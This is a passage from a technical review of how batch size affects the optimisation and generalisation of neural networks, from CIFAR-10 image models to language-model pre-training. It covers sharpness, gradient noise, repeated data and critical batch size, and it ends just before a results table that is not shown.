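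Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of batch size directly. They trained a VGG11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy, at batch sizes from 100 to 5,000 and at many learning rates. Raising the learning rate flattened the minimum at every batch size. At batch size 100 it also improved test accuracy, but at 5,000 test accuracy stopped improving while the minimum kept getting flatter. Some small-batch runs were clearly more accurate than large-batch runs with about the same top Hessian eigenvalue, which measures the sharpness of the minimum.

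They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions by using the gradient from a point slightly uphill of the current weights. At batch 100, SAM gave flatter minima and better accuracy. At batch 5,000 it still gave flatter minima, but accuracy stayed level or fell a little. If sharpness were the reason large batches generalise badly, reducing it should have helped most at batch 5,000.

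A large learning rate $\eta$ rules out sharp minima because the weights cannot settle in them. In a valley of curvature $h$, each full-batch step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started, so the weights leave the valley. The flatter minima that remain may still not generalise well. Kaur's team found that the large-batch eigenvalues were close to $2/\eta$, as this predicts. However, they measured the ordinary eigenvalue, so their result does not rule out that a better-behaved measure of sharpness might predict generalisation.

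Work from 2025 and 2026 has looked for a better measure of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces one based on the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which rescaling doesn't change, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that sharpness explains generalisation only when combined with a measure of the network's complexity. They were responding to an earlier study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Formulas that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

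Cheng's team looked at pairs of trained networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity. They tested the prediction that this network would have the smaller train-test gap in loss, and counted how often it was wrong. Guessing would be wrong about half the time. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, the prediction was wrong for 49.5% of pairs when sharpness meant curvature at the minimum. It was wrong for only 3.4% when sharpness meant the average rise in loss after much larger random changes to the weights, typically about half of each weight's own size.

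The result held up better when complexity was measured by the size of the network's outputs. With four architectures pooled, 2.1% of predictions were wrong, against 29.9% when complexity was measured by the size of the weights. This success may be partly built in, because cross-entropy loss punishes confident mistakes, so a network with large outputs will tend to have a high test loss almost by construction. For a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, every combination of two measures gave wrong predictions for at least about 28% of pairs.

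Large-batch training often leads to sharper minima, and some versions of sharpness, combined with other measures, can predict quite well which networks generalise better. But the evidence that sharpness causes the gap is weak, because networks trained with large batches can become flatter without generalising better, or match the test accuracy of small-batch networks while staying sharp.

### Noise and the ratio of learning rate to batch size

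Another of Kaur's experiments points towards gradient noise as the explanation. When they raised the batch size and the learning rate together, keeping the ratio between them fixed, test accuracy barely changed while the top eigenvalue fell. Accuracy therefore followed the ratio rather than the curvature, as one would expect if gradient noise is what helps, because the ratio measures how much of that noise reaches the weights.

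To see why, go back to one weight. The batch gradient has an error of variance $\sigma^2/B$, and a step multiplies it by the learning rate $\eta$, so each step adds a random error of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. That figure can't be compared directly between runs with different learning rates, because a run with a smaller rate needs more steps to cover the same ground. Let $t$ be the sum of the learning rates over a stretch of training, which sets how far a steady slope moves the weight. The stretch takes $t/\eta$ steps, and the variances of independent errors add:

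$$\frac{t}{\eta} \times \frac{\eta^2 \sigma^2}{B} = t\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\eta}{B}$$

For the same progress, the amount of noise is proportional to $\eta/B$, a ratio that Smith and colleagues call the temperature. In a valley of curvature $h$, each step pulls the weight towards the bottom and adds a fresh error, and the two effects balance when the weight's variance is about $\eta\sigma^2/(2hB)$. The average loss is then about $\eta\sigma^2/(4B)$ above the bottom, whatever the curvature, much as temperature sets the average energy of a particle. With momentum $m$, the effective learning rate $\eta/(1-m)$ replaces $\eta$.

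The linear scaling rule holds the temperature constant. For example, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is 0.00078 both for batch 64 with a learning rate of 0.05 and for batch 512 with 0.4. But the learning rate can't rise indefinitely, because above $2/h$, where $h$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, the weights bounce out of the valley. The temperature therefore has to drop past some batch size. In Smith's 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for plain SGD grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stayed flat. Test accuracy began to fall at the same point.

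Those runs mix a loss of noise with a loss of training progress, so the equal-step runs are the better test. Each took 9,765 steps according to the paper's table (the 9,725 quoted earlier comes from its introduction and appears to be a slip). These are the full results:

| Batch size | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss | Best effective learning rate | Learning rate ÷ batch size, in thousandths |
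|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5 | 0.232 | 4 | 15.6 |
| 512 | 94.2 | 0.171 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 1,024 | 94.5 | 0.107 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 2,048 | 94.9 | 0.058 | 8 | 3.9 |
| 4,096 | 94.7 | 0.025 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.6 | 0.017 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16,384 | 92.5 | 0.019 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 32,768 | 89.9 | 0.039 | 32 | 1.0 |

The smallest batches do worse because they process little data in 9,765 steps, only 50 epochs at batch 256. At batch 32,768, the network had a lower training loss than at 2,048 but made about twice as many errors on the test images. Training for fewer steps at batch 16,384 did not improve accuracy, so ordinary overtraining doesn't explain the extra errors.

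The last column does not fit the theory perfectly. The ratio falls overall as the batch grows, but at 8,192 it is a quarter of its value at 16,384, and the accuracy is two points higher. The best learning rate at 8,192 is out of line with those at neighbouring batch sizes, so this may be a quirk of one search. The ratio may also stop being a good summary once the learning rate has hit its limit.

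Smith's team repeated the test on a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, this time with 156,250 steps. Accuracy peaked at 94.6% at a batch size of 128, then fell to 93.8% at 1,024 and 93.0% at 2,048. That would mean the gap starts far below 4,096, the batch size at which Hoffer's networks had caught up with small-batch training. The evidence is weaker, though, because the run at 1,024 lasted 3,200 epochs, and the same kind of network got worse after 400 epochs even at a batch size of 64.

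The main theoretical reason to start with small batches and grow them later is that a network seems to need a certain amount of noise early on, however long it trains, and little at the end. Holding the batch at 64, Smith and colleagues varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold, while the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed the same beyond 400 epochs, and the best final rate dropped quickly.

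If noise is the active ingredient, adding it to a large batch should help. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, found that it does. Their method raises the noise without touching the learning rate or the batch size, and large-batch training with it generalised better than small-batch training. The kind of noise matters, however. Geiping and colleagues added simple random noise to full-batch gradients on CIFAR-10, and accuracy went from 75.42% to 61.41% with one type and 79.25% with another, both far below SGD. (The full-batch baseline took only 300 steps, so noise was hardly its main problem.)

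### Training with no noise at all

A different way to test the noise explanation is to remove all the noise and try to match SGD anyway. The full-batch ResNet-18 runs by Geiping's team did this, adding one change at a time:

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
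| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Plus a gradient penalty on blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Most of the original 20-point deficit arose because training had not progressed far enough. Training for longer and clipping the gradients brought the training loss down to about SGD's level, but the test error was still around 6%, against 4% for SGD. That remaining two-point difference is a true train-test gap, and the penalty closed it. The penalised runs also used twice the learning rate, but doubling the rate without the penalty gave only 93.75% test accuracy, so the improvement came from the penalty.

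The penalty comes from theory about what small-batch SGD does implicitly. To a good approximation, SGD with $K$ batches per epoch behaves as if it were minimising

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert g_k(w) \rVert^2$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient on batch $k$ alone and $\lVert g_k \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The average of $\lVert g_k \rVert^2$ is roughly $\lVert G \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/B$, where $G$ is the full gradient and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the per-example gradients summed over all the weights. So the extra term is about

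$$\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert G \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}$$

Full-batch gradient descent includes the $\lVert G \rVert^2$ term but lacks the term containing $\eta/B$, the same ratio as before.

Suppose the gradient for one weight is +1 on half of the batches and −1 on the other half. The full gradient is zero, so plain full-batch training leaves the weight where it is. The penalty is not zero, and it pushes the weights towards values where the individual batches agree. A solution that suits each part of the training set separately seems more likely to suit new images as well. Geiping's team computed the penalty explicitly on fixed blocks of images that they never reshuffled, so the batches added no randomness. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD made almost no difference (95.81% accuracy), as one would expect if SGD already had it.

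Full-batch training and SGD were nearly as close in the runs without random augmentation. On the unaltered images, the penalised full-batch run reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning. With ten fixed altered copies of every image in the training set, the full-batch run reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

These results show that noise isn't necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Noise may still be useful, since the penalty that replaced it is a formula for what the noise does on average. The results fit well with the VGG11 experiment from *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, where a similar penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost to large batches. Replacing the noise took ten times as many epochs as SGD and extra gradient calculations at every step. It also produced a visibly flatter loss around the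 final weights, so these runs don't settle whether flatness has an effect of its own.

Theory gives some reason to doubt that a penalty can always replace noise. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes earlier results on the toy model above, in which large learning rates reliably improve SGD but can harm full-batch descent when only a few inputs matter. Other experiments suggest that large steps may not find solutions with few non-zero coefficients without some randomness. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a realistic image classifier, and the ResNet-18 results suggest it need not. Single-pass training has almost no train-test gap, so there may be nothing for either the noise or the penalty to improve.

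## Does the gap appear when language models are pre-trained?

Large batches make language models worse, but when training passes over the data only once, nearly all of the harm is a higher loss than small batches reach on the same amount of data. A gap between training and test performance, like the one on CIFAR-10, appears when training repeats the same text.

### Why one pass leaves no train-test gap

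In single-pass training, each new batch is as unfamiliar to the model as held-out text. Let $w_t$ be the weights just before step $t$ and $L(w)$ the expected loss on new text. On average over the possible batches,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \ell(x, w_t)\right] = L(w_t)$$

The equality fails on a second pass because earlier steps have already moved the weights to lower the loss on these same sentences. The left side falls below the right, and the difference is the train-test gap. Collections of web text contain some duplicates, so the equality is only approximate even on the first pass.

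Keskar's explanation of the gap relied on the training loss and the test loss having their lowest points in slightly different places. With fresh data, the two losses are the same function, and each batch gives a noisy estimate of its slope. Batch size could still matter, because a neural network's loss has many valleys, and noisy small-batch training might reach better ones than large-batch training can.

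### The same models on fresh and reused data

Vyas and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of model on both fresh and reused data. One was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Another was a convolutional network on ImageNet, and the third was GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the web-text collection C4. For the reused-data runs, they cut the data to 50,000 images, 128,000 photographs and about 100 million tokens. (The full ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated one with ten epochs on randomly altered photographs.)

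At first the reused-data runs followed the fresh-data runs closely. Then the large-batch runs on reused data levelled off, while the small-batch runs reached a lower loss. With fresh data, the larger batch had the lower loss throughout.

All these comparisons were at an equal number of steps, and the language-model runs used the same learning rate at every batch size. A larger batch then has less noise and more data, so its lead on fresh data is expected if noise has no hidden benefit. The reversal on reused data is harder to interpret, because the larger batch also starts repeating the data sooner. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a batch of 512 gets through 100 million tokens in about 95 steps, while a batch of 64 needs about 760. After the same number of steps, the large-batch model has read every text eight times as often, which may partly explain the reversal.

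In a second experiment, Vyas's team tested growing the batch during training. They trained GPT-2 small for 2,880 steps with batches of 64 sequences, then switched to 512 for the remaining 40% of the run. The loss dropped sharply after the switch, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted slightly later. When they switched from 512 to 64, the loss jumped and then followed a shifted small-batch curve.

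The one-weight valley from the previous section suggests why. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ in a valley of curvature $h$, the average position of the weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_t] = (1 - \eta h)^t \, w_0$$

and the batch size does not appear in it. Noise only scatters the weight around this path, which costs an extra loss of about $\eta\sigma^2/(4B)$. Going from 64 to 512 removes seven-eighths of that extra loss as soon as the old scatter has died away. Vyas and colleagues prove a general version for any bowl-shaped quadratic loss, with noise of constant size. They conjecture that real networks on fresh data behave in a similar way, with every batch size following roughly one "golden path".

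Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared predictions. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives 70% and 30% to two possible words and another gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the switch to large batches, the distance between the switched model and a model trained with large batches throughout was about the same as between two large-batch models with different random seeds. So for these models and batch sizes, starting with small batches did not lead to a worse model.

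Comparisons at equal steps don't account for the extra data that larger batches use. The loss gap at equal data appeared when Vyas's team plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images processed. Larger batches did worse, whether the images were fresh or reused.

### The loss gap at equal data

Most of the evidence on text comes from runs that hold the number of tokens fixed and change the batch size. Marek and colleagues trained a 30-million-weight model with SGD without momentum, Adam, Adafactor and Muon, and found that the size of the gap depended strongly on the optimiser. Adafactor is a variant of Adam that saves memory by storing only row and column totals of the squared gradients. Muon reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in all directions. All four optimisers reached nearly the same loss at the smallest batches, but their losses diverged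 as the batch grew.

Marek's team suggest that step length is responsible. A run with few steps has to take long ones, and long steps overshoot in directions where the loss curves sharply. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 10,000 in another. Plain SGD must keep its learning rate below 0.0002 to avoid diverging in the steep direction, so each step closes at most 0.02% of the remaining distance in the flat one. That leaves 94% of the distance after the 286 steps that batch size 4,096 allows, and practically none after the 1.2 million steps of batch size 1. An optimiser that adjusts its step length to the direction can work with far fewer steps.

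Earlier studies had found that very small batches also did badly with Adam, which would make the best batch size an intermediate one. Marek's team traced this to Adam's constant $\beta_2$. A gradient's weight in the running average of squared gradients halves after $n$ steps, where $\beta_2^n = 1/2$. For the common value of 0.95, $n$ is about 13.5. At 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, that is a memory of about 7 million tokens. At batch size 1 it is only about 14,000, too few for a reliable average. To keep the memory the same in tokens when the batch size goes from $B$ to $B^*$, one sets

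$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

which turns 0.95 at batch 512 into 0.9999 at batch 1. They repeated an experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than 128 and 256, changed only $\beta_2$ by this rule, and the disadvantage of the small batches disappeared. The square-root rule for the learning rate did not hold up in their tests. Between batch sizes 1 and 1,024 it calls for a 32-fold increase, and the best increase was about threefold.

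The batch size at which the gap opens, called the critical batch size, varies between training runs. GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 2.5 billion tokens with Adam, reached about the same best loss at batch sizes 1 and 512, even though the larger batch allowed only about 4,800 steps. The larger batch needed much more careful tuning because its loss rose quickly away from the best settings, whereas almost any reasonable learning rate came close to the best loss at batch size 1. Comparing batch sizes with untuned settings will therefore overstate the gap.

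That caution also applies to the largest model in the same study, which has 1.3 billion weights. Adam at batch size 1 beat Adam at batch size 512, and plain SGD at batch size 1 matched it. But the large-batch run used settings copied from GPT-3, because a full search would have taken too much compute. In the 124-million-weight model, tuning the large-batch run brought it level with small-batch Adam. Processors also did 30% to 70% less useful work per second with only one or two sequences per batch, so Marek's team recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy.

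Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, measured the gap with more thorough tuning. They trained a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers at four batch sizes, and searched each combination one setting at a time until no neighbouring value gave a clear improvement. Besides Adam and Muon, they included Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of the gradient, and two methods that track how the gradients in the rows and columns of a weight matrix vary together. These are Shampoo and SOAP, which runs Adam in the coordinates that such statistics pick out. The validation losses were:

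| Optimiser | 128K tokens per batch | 512K | 1M | 2M | Loss added from 128K to 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 3.254 | 3.276 | 3.297 | 3.383 | 0.130 |
| Shampoo | 3.265 | 3.281 | 3.309 | 3.362 | 0.097 |
| Muon | 3.266 | 3.277 | 3.311 | 3.366 | 0.100 |
| Adam | 3.315 | 3.339 | 3.403 | 3.478 | 0.163 |
| Lion | 3.318 | 3.391 | 3.445 | 3.556 | 0.239 |
| *Number of steps* | 13,000 | 3,250 | 1,625 | 813 | |

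Every optimiser's loss rose with every increase in batch size, so tuning and a good optimiser shrink the gap but don't close it. The best loss at 2 million tokens is 0.109 higher than the best at 128,000, which means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. The last doubling, from 1 million to 2 million tokens, adds 0.065 to the best loss, more than the 0.044 added between 128,000 and 1 million.

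In Marek's runs, the choice of optimiser matters more as the batch grows. The best and worst optimisers differ by 0.064 at the smallest batch and 0.194 at the largest. SOAP is best up to 1 million tokens but third at 2 million, behind Shampoo and Muon. Adam loses 0.163 over the whole range, so a study using only Adam will report a larger gap than one using Shampoo.

The pattern also appears outside text. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam with SGD with momentum on text, images, DNA sequences and molecular graphs, keeping the number of training examples fixed. In all four, SGD did relatively better at small batches and Adam at large ones, although the crossover came at much larger batches for images. SGD's lead at very small batches was partly due to using the same value for Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, since tuning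 them separately brought Adam closer to SGD.

### Where the lost progress goes

Dang's team also tried to find which part of the model a larger batch harms. They took checkpoints from a Muon run with 128,000 tokens per batch and trained copies of each for another 134 million tokens in several ways. One copy kept the original settings. Another averaged gradients over 16 batches before each update, which imitates a batch of 2 million tokens, and multiplied the learning rate by 4, as the square-root rule prescribes. It ended with a higher loss than the copy with the original settings.

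A third copy used small-batch updates in the 768 directions with the steepest curvature, about 0.001% of the roughly 85 million directions, and large-batch updates in all the others. For continuations that began between steps 1,000 and 9,000, the small-batch updates in those 768 directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss. Using them in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

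The likely reason is that the square-root rule suits only the directions where noise is much larger than the slope. In those directions, averaging 16 batches makes each update more reliable. Where the slope is already clear, averaging doesn't help, and the model covers only a quarter of the distance because it takes a sixteenth of the steps, each 4 times as long.

Dang and colleagues chose their directions by curvature alone, ignoring differences in noise, so they tested only half of this explanation. Small-batch updates in the steep directions made no significant difference in continuations that began at step 11,000 or later, when the learning rate was falling. They also measured the loss shortly after a switch, and a run has time to recover from some of the effect later.

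Sharpness plays a different role in language-model pre-training than in the CIFAR-10 debate, which was about whether sharp minima generalise badly. In pre-training, a large-batch run with one learning rate for all directions makes too little progress along the steep ones, and this raises the training loss as much as the validation loss.

### When the text runs out

Good text is limited, so some developers train on the same collection many times, and the train-test gap can then grow. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on a pool of 1 billion tokens, at batch sizes from 16 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. These are the validation losses for three of the batch sizes, with the learning rate and weight decay tuned separately for each.

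| Passes over the data | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Batch 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.420 | 3.397 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3.260 | 3.230 | 3.469 |
| 4 | 3.147 | 3.108 | 3.224 |
| 8 | 3.066 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
| 12 | 3.034 | 2.996 | 3.198 |
| 16 | 3.021 | 2.982 | |
| 20 | 3.017 | 2.977 | |

The best loss was 2.977 at a batch size of 64, compared with 3.001 at 32 and 2.998 at 128. These differences are much larger than chance variation. When Min repeated some of the runs on three separately drawn pools of text, the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.003.

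Batch 512 at first gets too few steps, about 480 in one pass against about 3,800 at batch 64, and after that pass its loss is 0.6 higher. This is again the loss gap at equal data. More passes give it more steps, and by eight passes the gap has shrunk to 0.095. Its training loss then falls below that of batch 64, so it is no longer undertrained, but its validation loss stays higher and gets worse between passes 8 and 12, when the model is memorising the pool.

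Min's explanation is that small-batch noise acts as a regulariser, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, by keeping the model from fitting every quirk of the training text. Weight decay may also contribute, because the optimiser shrinks the weights a little at every step and a batch-512 run takes an eighth as many steps per pass over the data as a batch-64 run. Min therefore tuned weight decay separately at each batch size, and this tuning mattered much more for large batches than for batch 64.

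Batch 16 takes four times as many steps per pass as batch 64, and late in training it reaches a lower training loss but a higher validation loss. The extra steps fit the pool more closely, and at this size the added noise doesn't prevent that.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole deficit. Batch 16 was already 0.023 behind after a single pass, when hardly any data had been repeated, and this was more than half of its final deficit of 0.040. Min kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 for every batch size, the setting that Marek's team found handicaps small batches. Rescaling $\beta_2$ might therefore lower the best batch size or flatten the curve at small batch sizes.

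If regularisation is what large batches lack, supplying it in another form should help them most. Min tried this by changing how the text was presented on each pass, and then by adding weight decay to the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers):

| Treatment | Best loss, batch 64 | Best loss, batch 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same order every pass | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
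| Same sequences, reshuffled | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Documents cut into new sequences every pass | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| New sequences, plus shared input and output embeddings with weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

Each change helped batch 512 more than batch 64. Cutting new sequences also let batch 512 benefit from 24 passes instead of 8. In two smaller models, the complete recipe moved the best batch size from 64 to 128. This matches the image results, where extra regularisation recovered much of the accuracy that large batches had lost. More than half of the difference went away.

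The large batch can still be better when training time is limited. Eight passes at batch 512 take about as many steps as one pass at batch 64, roughly 3,800, and reach 3.124 compared with 3.397 for batch 64. With four times as many steps, batch 64 reaches 3.108, which batch 512 never reached with reshuffled sequences.

Min also tried to combine the speed of large batches with the noise of small ones. Adding artificial noise to large-batch gradients made training unstable, with repeated gradient spikes. Starting with large batches and shrinking them, the reverse of the usual schedule, gave no better validation loss for the time spent.

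## How large can a batch be before it wastes data?

A batch is too large when it needs noticeably more examples than a smaller one to reach the same loss. In Dang's language-model runs, every increase in batch size reduced data efficiency, slightly up to 512,000 tokens and severely by 2 million. Researchers can calculate where the loss of efficiency becomes steep from the noise in the gradient, which takes little compute, or they can train at several batch sizes and compare the losses. For language models, the two methods have given very different answers.

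### The best possible single step

McCandlish and colleagues start from one SGD update and work out how far it can lower the loss. Let $G$ be the true gradient and $g$ the estimate from a batch of $B$ examples, and suppose the loss has the same curvature $h$ in every direction. Moving the weights by $-\eta g$ changes the loss by about

$$-\eta\, G \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2} h \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

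The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the penalty for going too far, since the slope changes along the way. Averaged over all possible batches, $G \cdot g$ equals $\lVert G \rVert^2$, and $\lVert g \rVert^2$ equals $\lVert G \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/B$, with $\sigma^2$ again the per-example variance summed over all the weights. The expected improvement is therefore

$$\eta \lVert G \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} h \eta^2 \left( \lVert G \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B} \right)$$

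Noise enters only through the penalty. It does not reduce the average gain, but it lengthens the step in useless directions, so a noisy gradient calls for a smaller learning rate. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best one:

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{h} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + N/B}, \qquad N = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

The quantity $N$ is the gradient noise scale. Putting $\eta^*$ back into the expected improvement gives

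$$\text{best improvement} = \frac{\lVert G \rVert^2}{2h} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + N/B}$$

The first factor is the progress one step would make with an exact gradient, and the second is the fraction of that progress possible with a batch of $B$ examples. Assuming a noise scale of 1,000 examples, the table gives the steps and examples needed, each as a multiple of the fewest that any batch size would need for the same progress.

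| Batch size | Share of exact-gradient progress per step | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (a quarter of the noise scale) | 20% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 (equal to it) | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 (four times as large) | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |

Increasing the batch size from 250 to 1,000 examples cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 and takes 60% more data. The next fourfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.6 and takes 2.5 times the data. The formula for $\eta^*$ also gives the linear learning-rate rule, since the best learning rate is nearly proportional to $B$ far below the noise scale. Around the noise scale, it starts to level off.

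The same trade-off should hold roughly for a whole run. If $E$ is the number of examples and $S$ the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss, then

$$E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

McCandlish's team train at many batch sizes, fit this curve, and define the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$ as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. A run at $B_{\text{crit}}$ uses twice the minimum data and takes twice the minimum number of steps, so waste begins at batch sizes well below it.

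The theory predicts that $B_{\text{crit}}$ is about equal to the noise scale averaged over the run. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the critical batch size was 900 images and the noise scale was 2,000. For a small recurrent language model trained on news text, the figures were 100,000 and 150,000 tokens. Across all the tasks tested, which included video games, the two numbers usually agreed to within a factor of about ten, while their values ranged over about six orders of magnitude. That is impressive for such a crude argument, but a factor of ten is a large error when choosing a batch size.

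The critical batch size of 900 for CIFAR-10 fits the earlier results. With that value, the curve predicts that a batch of 4,096 needs nearly five times as much data as a batch of 128. Hoffer's large-batch networks were trained for the same number of epochs as the small-batch ones, so they were bound to fall behind.

Both numbers also grow during training. On the news text, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in training, compared with an average of 100,000 over the whole run. As the loss approaches its minimum, the true gradient shrinks while the differences between examples stay about as large as before, so $\sigma^2/\lVert G \rVert^2$ rises. This is the optimisation argument for growing the batch, and it doesn't depend on sharp minima or regularisation.

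### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation optimises each step separately, which may not give the best training run overall. It also treats the loss only as a function to minimise, so it cannot predict a gap between training and test performance. The noise scale depends on the training settings as well as the model and data. When McCandlish's team briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then went back once they restored the settings. A lower ratio lets the weights settle nearer the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the gradient is smaller. Too low a learning rate therefore inflates the noise scale.

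The assumption of equal curvature does more damage. Without it, the noise scale becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. This version gives more weight to the directions that curve most. It predicted the critical batch size better in the one task where they measured it, but it is expensive to measure, so people nearly always use $\sigma^2/\lVert G \rVert^2$.

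A single noise scale can obscure large differences between weights. Suppose two weights each have a per-example noise variance of 10, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.1. Averaging more examples helps the first weight until the batch reaches about 10, and the second until about 1,000. The combined noise scale is $20/1.01$, or about 20, because the first weight supplies nearly all of $\lVert G \rVert^2$. Using 20 as the batch limit would therefore ignore the second weight.

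For plain SGD that may be acceptable, since the second weight moves slowly anyway. But Adam rescales the step for each weight, and if one ignores its running averages, the average step on a weight with slope $G$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ is roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(B G^2)}}$$

in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight has its own noise scale here, and below it the useful part of the step grows as $\sqrt{B}$, where SGD would give a gain proportional to $B$. The one-step formula for SGD doesn't carry over, and neither does its learning rate. Later work has defined separate noise scales for sign-based optimisers and for Muon.

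### Measuring the limit by training

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, dropped the noise scale and measured the limit directly. They worked with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose weights and training data are public, and used saved copies from the training of the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They call the method branched training:

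1. Take one of these saved copies, called a checkpoint.
2. Continue from it in several separate branches, each with the batch size multiplied by some factor $k$ and the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, the rule for Adam.
3. Train every branch on 2 billion tokens.
4. Find the largest batch whose smoothed loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original batch is 1,024 documents and that multiplying it by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives final losses of 2.600, 2.598, 2.603, 2.607 and 2.615. A factor of 4 passes because its loss is within 0.01 of 2.598, the lowest loss from a smaller batch. A factor of 5 fails because its loss is 0.017 higher than 2.598, so the limit is 4,096 documents.

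A document here is a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The measured limit was close to zero at the very start of training, where the smallest branch tested had 64 documents. It rose steeply, then more slowly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two model sizes looked similar.

The level at which the batch-size limit flattens depends on choices in the method. Merrill's team say that they picked the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily and that a longer window could give a larger limit. Changing the batch size disturbs the optimiser and makes the loss jump, and each branch needs some steps to recover. In 2 billion tokens, a branch with 1,024 documents per batch takes about 480 steps, while one with 8,192 takes 60. Some of the levelling-off may therefore come from the fixed window, which gives the largest batches few steps to recover. The method also assumes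 that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens won't fall behind later.

Merrill and colleagues also computed the ordinary noise scale for the same models, by comparing the size of gradients from single documents with that of gradients from batches of 64, averaged over 4,096 batches. It was several orders of magnitude below the measured limit. It rose in a similar way to the limit for the 1-billion-weight model, but its trend did not clearly match for the 7-billion-weight model. This matters in practice because the GPT-3 report mentioned the noise scale as a guide to batch size. It seems plausible that, as in the two-weight example, a few large, clear gradient components set the noise scale while many small ones still gain from bigger batches, but Merrill's experiments don't test that.

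### Growing the batch as the limit grows

Because the limit starts low and rises, it suggests increasing the batch size during training. Merrill and colleagues began with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens, when they judged that the measured limit had reached 2,048 and 4,096 documents. They multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{2}$ at each doubling. They trained a 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero, a stage they call mid-training. The two controls used constant batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. In this table, the last three columns give the loss after mid-training on two outside text collections and on the correct answers to sets of test questions, the last in bits per byte of text.

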